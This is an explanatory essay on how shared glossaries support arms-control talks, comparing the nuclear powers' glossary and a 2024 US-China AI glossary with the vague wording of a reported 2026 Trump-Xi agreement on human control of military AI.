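Governments and experts have tried to agree on vocabulary before negotiating. In 2011, the five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises (the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain) agreed to write a joint glossary of nuclear terms, with China leading the work. They published it in 2015, with 227 terms in English, Chinese, French and Russian. It concentrates on technical vocabulary, much of it from existing agreements, and does not resolve the countries' disagreements about nuclear strategy.

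American and Chinese scientists published a longer bilingual glossary in 2008, with about 1,000 terms. Such work can reveal differences in meaning that a dictionary doesn't show. For example, the Chinese word for deterrence, *weishe* (威慑), can also cover compelling another country to do something, which American strategists treat as a separate idea.

For AI, the nearest equivalent is a glossary of terms published in 2024. It came out of unofficial talks between the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy. Experts rather than government negotiators wrote it, so it doesn't bind the United States or China. Negotiators could start from it, but it doesn't establish which incidents a government must report or which models it may not build.

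The nuclear glossary took about four years to write, with decades of treaties and inspections to draw on. An AI glossary would need frequent revision, because the usual meanings of terms such as "agent" and "frontier model" have changed within a few years. It could still be worth producing early, since a disagreement about a word does much less harm before a treaty takes effect than after one government has accused another of breaking it.

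### What Trump and Xi agreed

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while China's account was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, described a more specific agreement on November 20. Lawder and Chiacu report that he called it one of the trip's major achievements (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). But Voice of America found no mention of that agreement in any written statement released after the talks (*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, November 2026).

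Faisal (2026), in *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, quotes Bessent as saying that "Humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". Bessent added that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". "SI" stands for superintelligence, the Trump administration's term for advanced AI.

China's wording is broader in one way, because it covers civilian as well as military AI. It is also stronger, because it refers to control, and a person can be involved in a decision without controlling it. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 used nearly the same phrase, so the wording may reflect a standing Chinese position more than anything the two leaders agreed on in Shenzhen.

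Bessent's version is also unclear, since he referred to "any" military decision and then only to "major" actions. The scope of "SI" would depend on the translation. If a Chinese translator wrote *chaoji zhineng* (超级智能), the literal equivalent of superintelligence, the commitment might cover no system that exists today. If the translator wrote *rengong zhineng* (人工智能), the ordinary word for AI, it would cover simple software that armies have used for years.

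Suppose a commander switches on an air defence system in the morning, and it shoots down incoming missiles all day without further human approval. A human was involved in the decision to switch it on, but whether the system is under human control depends on whether the commander can follow what it is doing and stop it in time. A single interception also may not count as a major military action. The US and Chinese governments could reach opposite conclusions about the same system, and they have no agreed text to consult. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

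The United States and China made a clearer commitment in November 2024, when Presidents Xi and Biden agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included the commitment in their written accounts. It did not define "control", but it covered only one decision about one kind of weapon, which left much less room for the English and Chinese versions to differ in meaning.
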